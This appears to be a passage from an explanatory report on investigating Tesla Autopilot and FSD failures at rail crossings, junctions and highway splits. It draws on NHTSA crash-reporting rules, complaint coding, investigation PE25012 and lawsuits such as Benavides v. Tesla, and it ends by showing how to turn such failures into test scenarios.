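The cases differ in ways that matter for diagnosis. In Ohio, a driver reported that FSD drove through a lowered crossing arm although the warning lights had been flashing for several seconds. In March 2026, a Model 3 hit an arm at 23 mph near West Covina, California. Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, reported from the dashcam video that the driver seems to have braked only around the moment of impact. Perhaps neither the software nor the driver detected the arm in time. A Texas owner said that his car pushed through to the far side of the tracks with a train coming, and that he braked only then (Electrek, 2026).

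In another case, in August 2026, a Tesla running the then newest version of FSD approached a crossing at 9 mph while the lights flashed and the train sounded its horn. The car slowed, apparently in response, then tried to cross, and the driver braked. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, reports that the video shows the self-driving indicator switched on, so there is evidence beyond the driver's word that FSD was active.

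A car travelling at 9 mph can stop in about 2 metres once it brakes firmly, so late detection at long range cannot explain the August case. The software may have failed to recognise the signal even at close range, or it may have recognised it and treated slowing down as enough, as a driver does at a give-way sign.

Several things could make crossings harder than ordinary traffic lights, although none of these reports establishes a cause. American crossing signals use two red lamps that flash alternately, so software that expects a steady red light may misread them. The gate arm is thin and may cover only part of the road. A car also meets far fewer active crossings than traffic lights, so a neural network has fewer examples to learn from. At a crossing without lights or gates, the software has to detect the train itself, which presents the same difficulty as a truck driving across the car's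 path.

The car must also plan for traffic beyond the tracks. If there is a queue, it must wait before the crossing until there is room for its whole length on the far side. A system that simply follows the vehicle ahead could stop on the rails even if it detected every signal.

According to Electrek, NBC found more than 40 social-media reports of problems at rail crossings, and a train struck a Tesla using FSD in Pennsylvania in 2025. These reports can't give a failure rate, because people rarely post videos of cars that stop correctly and the number of crossings FSD has handled safely is not public. But a collision with a train can kill many people at once, so crossing failures are worth testing for even if they are rare.

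### Roundabouts and diverging diamonds

The document that opened PE25012 does not mention roundabouts or diverging diamonds. This does not mean that Teslas handle them well, because NHTSA grouped its reports by what the car did, and a failure at an unusual junction could be listed under a more general heading.

A diverging diamond is a highway interchange where the two directions of the crossing road swap sides between two sets of traffic lights. This lets drivers turn left onto the highway without cutting across oncoming traffic. Between the lights, American drivers have to drive on the left. Software that is strongly biased towards the right-hand side could therefore choose the wrong carriageway, and a map from before the interchange was converted would make the error more likely. Someone complaining about this would probably say that the car entered opposing lanes, so investigators would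 need the location or a satellite image to see that the layout was involved.

At a roundabout, the car has to choose a lane before it enters, give way to traffic already going round, and leave at the right exit. A mistake at each step looks different: the car cuts across another lane at its exit, pulls out in front of someone, or takes the wrong road. Cars turn continuously as they go round, so the software cannot predict their positions accurately by extending their current heading in a straight line. For a car travelling at 20 mph on a circle with a radius of 20 metres, a prediction two seconds ahead would be wrong by about 8 metres, more than two lane widths. A system that makes this error may wait for cars that are about to leave, or pull out in front of cars that are staying on.

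## Finding failure patterns in complaints and crash reports

A single report of a car running a red light could describe a fault that will recur, a rare error, or a driver who was not using the automation at all. Investigators can start to tell these apart by comparing many reports, in six steps:

1. Collect owner complaints, mandatory crash reports, and field reports, which are accounts that dealers, service staff and fleet operators send to the carmaker.
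2. Remove duplicates, so that each incident counts once.
3. Code each incident by road layout, manoeuvre, software version and any warning the driver got.
4. Group the incidents by location.
5. Obtain the cars' logs.
6. Try to reproduce the failure.

Outsiders can attempt the first four steps with public records, although most field reports stay with the carmaker. Getting the logs usually takes a regulator's legal powers or a lawsuit.

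### What carmakers must report

Unlike owners, carmakers have no choice about reporting serious crashes, which NHTSA's Standing General Order requires them to do. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to crashes on public roads in the United States if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The crash must also have at least one of these outcomes:

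| Outcome | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies | Report | Report |
| Someone goes to hospital for treatment | Report | Report |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report | Report |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle involved | Report | Report |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | No report | Report |
| Property damage only | No report | Monthly report, with some exceptions |

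Except for the monthly reports, the maker must file each report within five days of learning of the crash. A news story, an owner's complaint or a lawsuit is enough to start this period, even if the maker has not verified the claim.

The 2025 changes made the order less demanding. Until then, a tow-away alone required a Level 2 report, and some crashes had a one-day deadline. Companies now update a report only when they learn something new, and two companies need to report the same crash only if they have different information. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA rejected a request to drop Level 2 from the order and kept the thresholds unchanged. It also declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

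These thresholds exclude many of the failures that matter at complex layouts. If a car goes straight from a turn-only lane and scrapes another car, the maker doesn't have to report it unless an airbag deploys or someone goes to hospital. If a car steers into a gore area and the driver corrects it in time, there is no crash to report. Owner complaints are the main public record of such events.

Redactions also remove information from the crash reports. A company can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written narrative. Without the narrative, a reader often can't tell whether a lane was turn-only. NHTSA itself withholds the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number (VIN).

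Journalists partly get around this by matching the records to crashes already in the news. Lambert connected the fatal stop-sign crash in Buena Vista to a federal record this way. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three more cases in November. The method works best for fatal crashes, because minor ones seldom make the news.

### Crashes missing from the files

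A carmaker can only report the crashes it knows about. Tesla's cars send crash data automatically, but NHTSA found that Tesla largely receives it only when a crash sets off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or the bonnet mechanism that protects pedestrians. Airbags deployed in 18% of the crashes that US police recorded in 2021. If Autopilot crashes are similar, Tesla's automatic data would miss most of them. It would also miss crashes where the car has no mobile signal or the crash breaks its antenna. The same gap affects the crash rates that Tesla publishes.

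Many crashes without an airbag deployment fall below the order's reporting thresholds, so the 18% figure does not mean that Tesla fails to report 82% of the crashes it should. The gap matters most when someone goes to hospital after a crash in which nothing deployed, because Tesla must report that crash but may hear of it only from the owner.

Most other makers know even less. The majority of those NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to report crashes, and some cars record little about whether the automation was on. A maker with good data can therefore look more dangerous than one with poor data. Companies also don't have to state how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive, so NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that the counts are not adjusted for exposure. Tesla's prominence in these files reflects its telemetry and fleet size as well as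 its cars' behaviour. The order covers only US crashes, so those of the Mercedes-Benz city system in China would not appear.

Reports can also arrive late. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an audit of Tesla after the agency noticed many reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. NHTSA asked about database outages and faulty communication modules in the cars, and why Tesla had not reported a crash that, according to a newspaper, killed four people. Anyone plotting these reports over time should use the crash date and expect the totals for recent months to rise.

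### Removing duplicates

One crash can produce an owner complaint, a mandatory report, several updates to that report and a news story. NHTSA's public files help identify some of these duplicates. Each mandatory report keeps its identifier when the maker updates it, so an investigator can keep the latest version and discard the rest. A "Same Incident ID" connects reports from different companies about the same crash, although a missing or mistyped VIN can break the connection.

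Investigators have to match owner complaints to crash reports themselves. They can compare VINs, because the crash files and the public copies of the complaints quoted below both show the first 11 of the 17 characters. Different cars can share those 11 characters, so the month, the model and the account of what happened also have to match.

Duplicates are common. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the agency's Autopilot investigation (EA22002), lists 702 entries from four kinds of source for 467 crashes, so about a third of the entries are repeats.

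Only 12 of those 467 crashes appeared in owner complaints. PE25012, the investigation of FSD's traffic violations, began with 58 reports, of which 44 were complaints, and only three of those complaints involved a crash. Complaints and crash reports largely cover different events, so searching only one would miss much of what the other contains.

### Coding a complaint from Las Vegas

In February 2026, a Tesla owner complained to NHTSA that FSD had gone straight on from a left-turn-only lane. The complaint has the number 11720843. A third-party website reproduces it as vindecoder.site's *2026 Tesla Model Y Complaint* (2026). An investigator could code it like this:

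| Field | Code |
|---|---|
| Car | 2026 Tesla Model Y |
| Date and place | 14 February 2026, Las Vegas; street not stated |
| Layout | Left-turn-only lane with pavement arrows; type of signal not stated |
| Manoeuvre | Went straight on |
| Automation | FSD, according to the owner; version not stated |
| Warning | None that was clear or timely, according to the owner |
| Time to react | Less than one second, by the owner's estimate |
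| Conditions | Clear weather, visible and unobstructed markings |
| Outcome | Collision with a vehicle going straight; two injuries |
| Fault | Police blamed the Tesla driver |
| Cause | Unknown |

The owner suggests "lane interpretation errors", but that is a diagnosis and does not belong in the column for what the car did. It is unclear whether the other vehicle was beside the Tesla in a through lane or coming the other way, and a test would need to reproduce the right situation.

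The police finding does not settle whether FSD failed, since a Level 2 driver is responsible either way.

The next step is to look for a matching crash report, which would show that Tesla had also recorded automation as on. The complaint mentions two injuries but no hospital visit or airbag deployment, so Tesla may not have had to file a report, and the lack of one would be only weak evidence that automation was off.

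The complaint's official category is "Electrical System". *2026 Tesla Model Y Complaint* (vindecoder.site, 2025) reproduces another Tesla owner's complaint about red lights, which is filed under "Forward Collision Avoidance". Neither category would lead an investigator to a junction failure, so the search has to cover what the owners wrote.

### Sorting thousands of records

Keyword searches return many irrelevant records. "Red light", for instance, could refer to a traffic signal or a warning lamp on the dashboard. NHTSA demanded Tesla's internal records for investigation PE25012. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) reports that Tesla searched for words people might use to describe a traffic violation and got many unrelated items. In January 2026, Tesla still had to read 8,313 records before anyone could analyse the incidents. At about 300 a day, that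 would take about 28 days.

A language model can do the first sort by reading each full description and filling in the same fields as a human coder. The main danger is that it adds details the owner left out, such as writing "FSD" where the owner wrote only "self-driving". Such errors are easier to find if the model must answer "not stated" when a detail is missing and quote the words that support each code.

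People still need to check the records that the model rejects, because a missed failure will never reach the later steps. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen rejected records and find nothing relevant, then at 95% confidence, up to about 1% of all rejected records could still be relevant, or about 80 out of 8,000. The check would take one day at Tesla's pace, and a larger sample would reduce the uncertainty.

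### How NHTSA sorted 956 Autopilot crashes

EA22002 shows that much of a large collection of crashes can be excluded during coding. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It examined 446 in detail, using video, crash recorders and logs. For the other 510, it relied mainly on Tesla's written narratives, with video and logs for some. Where video and logs were unavailable, NHTSA gave its assessment a confidence level.

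| NHTSA's category | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 |
| Lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| Driver switched off the steering without meaning to | 111 |
| **Showing a trend** | **467** |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 |
| Too little information | 131 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or crash unrelated | 81 |
| FSD Beta | 75 |
| Other | 37 |
| **Set aside** | **489** |

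About one crash in seven had too little information to judge. The share was slightly higher in the detailed group, so some crashes cannot be judged even with logs and video.

The categories suited NHTSA's purpose, which was to find out whether Autopilot kept drivers attentive enough, and the investigation led to a recall of about two million cars. The categories are less useful for studying road layouts, because the published totals for frontal crashes do not separate a crash into a fire engine parked on a motorway from a crash into a truck crossing a rural highway.

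NHTSA set aside 75 crashes involving FSD Beta, the software that drives through junctions, and 60 of them came from the last year of the data. It presumably excluded them because the investigation concerned Autopilot. As a result, EA22002 contains little information about turn-only lanes or traffic lights, despite its size.

The other is the group of 165 crashes in which another vehicle was at fault. The Tesla may still have failed to respond, as in Williston and Delray Beach, so fault and system performance need separate columns.

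### The junction in Joppa

A simple calculation shows why the repeated red-light incidents at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, stand out. When the investigation opened, NHTSA had 25 reports in its red-light category. Assume that they are independent and that the United States has 300,000 signalled junctions, all equally likely to produce a report. Among 25 reports there are

25 × 24 ÷ 2 = 300 pairs,

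and each pair has a 1 in 300,000 chance of sharing a junction. The chance of at least one match is therefore about 300 ÷ 300,000, or 1 in 1,000. For three reports at the same junction, the chance falls to about 1 in 39 million.

Real traffic is far from even. If a tenth of the junctions carry 90% of the driving with FSD, the chance of a matching pair rises to about 1 in 120. It rises further if Tesla owners are concentrated in a few areas, as they probably are, but a coincidence remains unlikely even when traffic is quite uneven.

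Repeat reporters are a more serious problem, because the calculation does not apply to them at all. A commuter who passes the same junction every day may complain about it three times. One crash may produce both a complaint and a mandatory report. Other owners may read about a junction online and go there to see what their own cars do. Three complaints from one commuter would be good evidence that the commuter's car fails there repeatedly, but not that other cars do. An investigator should therefore count separate drivers and cars at each location, as well as reports.

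NHTSA worked with the Maryland Transportation Authority and the State Police before opening the investigation, and concluded that the problem might be repeatable. It did not publish how many incidents happened there or what caused them.

Members of the public would have trouble finding such a cluster, because NHTSA removes personal information, which can include road names, from complaints. The road names are blacked out in the second Tesla complaint mentioned above, in which the owner says the car stopped at a red light, then drove through it and another about 100 feet (30 metres) further on.

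An investigator can still use the layout by grouping this complaint with others about closely spaced signals and looking for junctions of that kind to test. Both lights were reportedly red, so mistaking one for the other would not by itself explain why the car set off.

### How NHTSA obtained the logs

PE25012 is a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage of a defect investigation. It opened on 7 October 2025 with 58 reports. By 3 December the total had reached 80, mostly because of 18 more owner complaints.

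That increase probably reflects publicity more than a sudden rise in failures. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) lists the first 44 complaints, whose ID numbers span about 98,000. The 18 complaints added by December all have higher numbers, and 11 of them fall within a span of 1,250. Judging by two complaints with known dates, NHTSA was issuing roughly 200 numbers a day, so those 11 owners complained over about a week, apparently in mid-October, just after news of the investigation.

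In December, NHTSA sent Tesla detailed questions about every relevant incident known to the company. Its list is a good template for anyone requesting logs:

| What NHTSA demanded | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|
| FSD version and map version at the time | Whether an update introduced or removed the error |
| Latitude and longitude | Whether incidents share a location |
| Signal colour that the software perceived, and what the screen showed | Whether perception failed, or only the display |
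| Planned movement and target lane | Whether the software intended the violation |
| Time from the first alert to the violation, and the car's speed at that alert | Whether the driver had a useful warning |
| The driver's steering, braking and accelerator inputs | Whether the driver caused or corrected the movement |
| Miles driven with FSD on, month by month | How often failures happen |

Mileage is the figure most lacking in public records. NHTSA asked Tesla to count every report separately, even when several concerned the same incident, and then to describe each crash once. The count of reports shows how information reached Tesla, while the count of crashes is the one to use for a failure rate.

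NHTSA waited much longer for answers than it had planned. Tesla's reply was originally due on 19 January 2026, but the company was also answering two other large requests and was still sorting its records. It expected to process only ten incidents a week once it had found them, so even 80 incidents would take eight weeks.

NHTSA moved most of the deadlines to 23 February, then granted further extensions. Tesla had until 9 March to supply logs, crash-recorder data and video, which it first had to convert into readable files. It had until 13 April to supply material on its own tests and software changes, which NHTSA agreed to limit to FSD (Supervised), leaving out the earlier Beta. The crash timelines were due by 17 April. For crashes without the agreed data, NHTSA accepted a written narrative instead, which is weaker evidence because the company under investigation writes it.

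NHTSA and Tesla had also met several times about the violations by April, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that NHTSA had closed PE25012, ordered a recall or moved the case to the next stage, an engineering analysis. A separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility, which is easy to confuse with this one in news coverage, reached that stage in March and covers about 3.2 million cars.

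A preliminary evaluation can last for years and end without a recall. In July 2026, NHTSA closed its 2022 evaluation of unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard. A pattern in complaints is a reason to investigate, but the regulator's response also depends on how severe the outcomes are.

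### Trying to reproduce the failure

The last step is to test whether the car repeats the failure. A tester should use the same software and map versions if possible, approach in the same lane and direction, and match the time of day, since glare and traffic can change what the cameras see. The driver must be ready to brake before the car enters the junction.

One clean run is weak evidence that a car can handle a road layout reliably. If a car fails on one approach in ten, a tester has a 65% chance of seeing the failure at least once in ten runs, and needs 29 runs to raise that chance to 95%. These figures assume the runs are independent, which they may not be if they all take place on the same quiet morning.

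A software update can also prevent testers from reproducing a reported failure. NHTSA says Tesla has taken action to address the problem in Joppa, so a car that now stops correctly there would not cast doubt on the original reports. If Tesla corrected only a map entry for that junction, the same error could persist wherever the map has the same mistake. Testers should therefore also try junctions with similar lane and signal layouts, particularly ones that have not appeared in the news.

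## Getting evidence from lawsuits

Someone who sues an American carmaker over a crash can demand the car's logs, the company's test records and its internal messages. Much of this material never becomes public, and each side presents the parts that help it win, so a court file can be detailed but one-sided.

### What each stage yields

In a product-liability case, the plaintiff (the person suing) argues that a defective product, or an inadequate warning about it, caused an injury.

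| Stage | What it yields | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Petition, or "complaint" in federal court | The plaintiff's account of the crash and the alleged defects | Allegations only, often written before the lawyers have seen any logs |
| Discovery | Logs, test records, internal messages, and depositions (sworn interviews before trial) | The best technical evidence, but often confidential |
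| Expert reconstruction | Speeds, distances, timings and an opinion on the cause | Others can check the measurements, but each side pays its own experts |
| Summary judgment | A judge's decision on which claims go to trial, often with a list of undisputed facts | The undisputed facts are strong evidence |
| Trial | Exhibits, and testimony under cross-examination | Fairly strong, because the other side can challenge it |
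| Verdict | Who is liable, for what share, and how much they owe | Seldom identifies which part of the system failed |
| Appeal | Rulings on legal errors | Adds little technical evidence |

The claims in a petition may look very different once logs are available. After a Tesla's fatal crash into a Texas home in 2026, the driver told police that the car was on Autopilot. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Global News' *Tesla driver in fatal Texas crash pressed accelerator 100%, NTSB probe says* (2026).

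During discovery, the two sides usually exchange documents without filing them in court. Judges often let a company mark its documents as confidential. The public usually sees a document only if someone attaches it to a motion or shows it to a jury, and even then a judge can seal it.

A settlement stops a lawsuit from producing more evidence. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla's crash cases rarely reach a jury because they are often dismissed or settled. The family of the driver who died in Mountain View sued Tesla in 2019, and Tesla settled on confidential terms in April 2024, just before the trial. No jury heard the evidence on why Autopilot steered into the gore area or decided how much blame Tesla deserved.

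Material that is already public usually stays public after a settlement. In a 2022 deposition for the Mountain View case, Ashok Elluswamy testified that for a 2016 video of a car driving itself, Tesla had mapped the route in advance and drivers had intervened during practice runs. Reuters reported the testimony in January 2023, more than a year before the settlement.

Court rulings also remain available after a case settles. In September 2026, Tesla settled a suit over a 2023 crash in which a Model S hit a fire truck on a Californian motorway, killing the car's driver. The judge had already called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading", according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026). A claim has to be plausible to go forward, so the judge had not found that the name misled the driver.

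### The Houston overpass

A lawsuit may establish little in its early stages, as in *Saint Amour v. Tesla*. Justine Saint Amour bought a used Cybertruck with FSD in February 2025. On 18 August it hit a concrete barrier on Houston's Eastex Freeway, where an overpass splits into a Y. She sued Tesla in a Texas state court for more than $1 million.

Her lawyers released dashcam video of the crash. According to Electrek's *Tesla says FSD was off before Cybertruck crash*, the video shows the truck going straight at what looks like highway speed, through traffic cones between the lanes and into the barrier.

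*Tesla Cybertruck Lawsuit*, an article on the website CarComplaints, quotes Saint Amour's petition as claiming that the truck was "on autopilot" and should have followed the curve to the right. She says she switched the system off and took the wheel, but too late. She also alleges that the steering was "unresponsive", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Fights $1M Crash Lawsuit* (2026).

KPRC's *Houston driver sues Tesla after Cybertruck on Autopilot crashes into overpass* (2026) says the truck suddenly veered towards the edge, but in the petition and the video it goes straight. A sudden veer would suggest that the software followed the wrong line, as in Mountain View. If the truck went straight where its road bends, it may have steered too little, approached too fast, or chosen the other branch of the split.

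It is also unclear which system was on. The petition refers to both "autopilot" and "the self-driving mode". 404 Media's *Cybertruck Tried to Drive 'Straight Off an Overpass' Attorney Claims* and Electrek report that FSD was engaged, while KPRC reports that Autopilot was. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, also wrote "Autopilot", but people often use that name loosely for either system. FSD is supposed to choose the correct branch of a split and follow it, while basic Autosteer only has to stay in its lane, so the error behind the crash could differ depending on which system was on.

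The public accounts also omit the truck's actual speed, the software version, the planned route, any warning, and whether the cones marked a temporary layout that the map did not show. The alleged defects do not supply these facts. For example, Saint Amour complains that the truck has no lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), but this does not explain why it went straight on.

Musk replied on 18 March 2026, "Logs show driver disengaged Autopilot four seconds before crashing." Saint Amour's lawyer agrees that she switched Autopilot off before the impact, but says she did so because it was already failing. Electrek argues that four seconds was too short to correct the truck's path.

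Four seconds of hard braking, at 8 metres per second squared, reduces a vehicle's speed by roughly 32 metres per second, or 72 mph. If Musk's figure is right, either the truck was going faster than that or Saint Amour did not brake hard for the whole four seconds, perhaps because she tried to steer first. The logs are needed to determine which of these happened.

The software could still be at fault in either case, depending mainly on whether the truck should already have been slowing down or turning when she took over. At a steady 60 mph, it would have been 107 metres from the barrier at that point. The switch-off would not exempt Tesla from reporting the crash, because it happened within the 30 seconds that NHTSA's order covers.

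*Tesla Sued After Self-Driving Cybertruck Crashes Into Barrier* (Martínez, 2026) reported the suit on 23 February. By early December there was no public sign of a ruling, settlement or trial.

### The Key Largo T-junction

*Benavides v. Tesla* went to a verdict, so much more of its evidence is public. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a 2019 Model S with Autopilot on. The two-lane rural road he was on was mostly unlit and ended at a T-junction.

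The junction was well marked. According to CleanTechnica's *Florida Judge Denies Tesla Motion For Summary Judgement In Wrongful Death Suit* (2025), it had a stop sign and a flashing red light, and the far side had four large red reflectors and a yellow sign with arrows pointing left and right.

McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car crossed the junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and severely injured him. McGee told police, "I was driving, I dropped my phone, and looked down", as Michigan Public's *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial* (2025) reported.

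McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which stopped the cruise control from braking. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) stated that his hands were on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds before the crash, and that the car gave him one audible and four visual alerts in the last 75 seconds. These alerts told him to hold the wheel and watch the road, and warned him that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator.

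The plaintiffs alleged that McGee got no alert as he ran the stop sign. Tesla describes several alerts, but none was about the junction, so both accounts could be true. The two sides also disagreed on whether automatic emergency braking was still active, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025).

### The fight over the car's data

According to Tesla, the car's data show that it detected the parked Tahoe and correctly classed it as outside its lane, which no witness could have known. The detection software was running in "shadow mode", which collects data in the background for future features but cannot brake or steer. Detection therefore worked, at least for the Tahoe, but Tesla had not designed the emergency braking to act on a vehicle outside the lane.

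Tesla's handling of this data became a major issue at the trial, and the plaintiffs accused the company of a cover-up. Tesla replied in August 2025 that the judge had found no bad faith and that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed the relevant data had survived. In October, however, the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

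An investigator should therefore try to preserve the car's computer, and have an independent expert copy it, before accepting that data is missing.

### The alleged defects

In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation. She let the plaintiffs go to trial on defective design and inadequate warnings. They alleged three design defects.

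| Alleged defect | The plaintiffs' argument | Tesla's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No geofencing (limits based on location) | Autopilot should not have worked on a road outside its operational design domain | Only one 2019 car, the hands-free Cadillac CT6, had such limits |
| Weak driver monitoring | A camera would have made McGee pay attention | Only four cars then used cameras to watch the driver |
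| Limited emergency braking | The car should have braked for the Tahoe | No 2019 car could have avoided this crash, and braking for objects outside the lane would cause false alarms |

Geofencing is the best supported of the three as a practical alternative. The Cadillac shows that it was possible in 2019, though unusual. Tesla objected that its system followed lane markings and did not depend on maps, and that drivers would lose a useful safety feature on other roads. But Tesla's software already recommended a lower speed on this road, so it had at least some information about the type of road.

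The braking argument is weaker. According to Tesla, its tests of top-rated 2019 cars found none that could have avoided the collision, and one of the plaintiffs' experts accepted that no Level 2 car of that year could have stopped at the sign by itself.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. McGee was not a defendant, because the plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled. The jury set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. Tesla had rejected an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026).

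Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the 11th Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla. The appeal was still pending in August, and no ruling was public by early December.

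Much of Tesla's appeal concerns how much it must pay. Tesla argues that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the company's share of the compensation, which would reduce its total to about $172 million. It also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to no more than that share, which would reduce the total to about $86 million. Without punitive damages, Tesla would owe $43 million.

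Tesla's main precedent is *Tesla v. Banner*, the suit over the Delray Beach truck crash. In 2025, a Florida appeals court ruled that the plaintiff could not seek punitive damages, because Autopilot was state of the art and Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers. Judge Bloom distinguished the Key Largo case because its plaintiffs had evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers and could have fixed them. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that the Key Largo jury made no specific findings about the company's moral culpability.

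The case established less about T-junctions than the large verdict might suggest. Autopilot in 2019 was not designed to stop for stop signs, so driving past one was not a malfunction. The case does show that Autopilot would run on a road ending in a junction it could not handle. According to Tesla, the verdict does not specify which theory of defect the jury accepted, so nobody can cite it as a finding that geofencing would have prevented the crash. The 33% is a share of blame, not a measure of the software's physical contribution to the crash. The case is also weak evidence about FSD, because FSD is supposed to stop at stop signs.

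### Was the driver warned?

Carmakers usually argue that the driver knew the system's limits and was responsible. This defence was strong in the Key Largo case. Tesla pointed out that McGee saw a reminder to pay attention every time he switched Autopilot on, and that he admitted the driving was his responsibility. He had passed this stop sign dozens of times, and the car had stopped there only when he braked. He had never read the owner's manual, so Tesla argued that better wording in it could not have helped him. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) also argues that manufacturers have no duty to warn of obvious risks such as distracted driving.

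The plaintiffs respond that makers must design for the way people can be expected to use a product. Florida's consumer-expectations test covers use "in a reasonably foreseeable manner" as well as the intended use. Tesla admitted that it knew of eight other crashes in which an inattentive driver had Autosteer on. McGee had repeatedly let go of the wheel for so long that the car locked him out of Autopilot.

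This evidence makes it easy to show that inattention was foreseeable, but harder to show that a different design would have changed what McGee did. The steering wheel sensor registered him as engaged because he was holding the wheel, although he was looking for his phone. A camera might have detected this, but nobody can know whether he would have looked up in time. Nobody can tell from a log whether he would have reached for the phone if Autopilot had been off.

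The plaintiffs also used Tesla's marketing to show what an ordinary buyer would expect. Judge Bloom allowed Musk's general statements about Autopilot for this purpose but excluded his statements about future or fully self-driving cars. Tesla complains that the jury heard some of the excluded statements anyway. She did not let the statements count towards punitive damages, because McGee had never heard them.

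The same problem arises when many buyers sue together. Tesla asked another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, to break up a class action over its self-driving claims, arguing that there was no proof every buyer had seen the statement at issue. The court broke up the class, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*.

Testers can use marketing as evidence of what drivers may believe about the system and how they may therefore misuse it. It does not help explain what the software did at a particular junction.

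### NTSB reports in court

NTSB accident reports contain some of the best crash analysis, but US law (49 USC 1154(b)) bars any part of a report from being used as evidence in a suit for damages arising from a matter the report mentions. The bar covers the agency's findings and its statement of probable cause, and helps keep its safety investigations separate from disputes over blame. Courts may admit the factual reports of NTSB investigators, which the agency's regulations treat differently.

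Plaintiffs suing over a crash that the NTSB has investigated cannot use the agency's conclusions as evidence, so they have to prove the cause through their own experts and evidence. If the NTSB's conclusions are missing from a trial record, that does not mean a court found them unconvincing. The ban applies only to the NTSB. In *Benavides*, the judge admitted evidence of crashes from an NHTSA report to show that Tesla knew about them, but told the jury not to infer a defect from them.

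Testers are free to use both agencies' reports. They should read the NTSB's public file alongside the court file, especially when a case has settled.

### A checklist for reading a court file

1. Find the latest version of the petition and any summary judgment ruling. Start with the facts that neither side disputes.
2. Identify the exact lane, direction and branch of the road. Use images from around the date of the crash, since markings and signs change.
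3. Write down what the car did separately from the alleged defect. "Went straight where the lane curved right" is something to test, but "lacked lidar" is not.
4. Establish which system was on, and its software version, from logs if possible. If the accounts differ, record both.
5. Build a timeline of speed, steering, braking, accelerator use, alerts and the moment the automation switched off. Note who extracted the data.
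6. Label every entry as undisputed, measured, an expert's opinion or one side's claim.
7. Check whether the maker designed the system for this layout. If not, test whether it switches on there and what it tells the driver. If so, test whether it handles the layout correctly.
8. Look for other crashes with the same layout and manoeuvre. Courts ask whether other crashes are "substantially similar" before treating them as evidence of a defect, and a tester should be just as strict.
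9. List the missing values, and give each a plausible range instead of a single guess.
10. Describe the failure in a sentence that a test could prove wrong. For Key Largo, it could be: "With Autopilot on and the accelerator pressed, the car approaches the T-junction at 62 mph without slowing down or warning the driver that the road ends."

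## Turning a failure into a test scenario

A one-sentence description of a failure, like the one for Key Largo, covers a single drive. Testers also need to know what the car does at other speeds, in other light and on similar roads, so they turn the description into a set of tests in which they control the conditions that matter.

### From a plain description to a fixed test

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) divides scenarios into three levels. Suppose a highway splits into a Y, as in the Houston lawsuit.

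| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional scenario | Plain language | With lane centring on, a car approaches the split in the right-hand lane, which curves to the right |
| Logical scenario | Parameters with ranges | Speed from 20 to 30 metres per second, curve radius from 200 to 1,000 metres, and so on |
| Concrete scenario | One value for each parameter | Speed of 25 metres per second, curve radius of 700 metres, and so on |

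Experts can discuss a functional scenario, but a simulator or track test needs a concrete one. The logical scenario connects the two, so that a team doesn't test and fix the system only for the exact conditions of one crash.

None of the three examples includes the car going straight on, because that is the failure and belongs in the pass and fail criteria. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a concrete scenario that fixes only the starting conditions from one that fixes every movement, as a recording does. A test needs the first kind, at least for the car under test, because forcing that car along its recorded path into the barrier would not test the software.

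### Describing the road in layers

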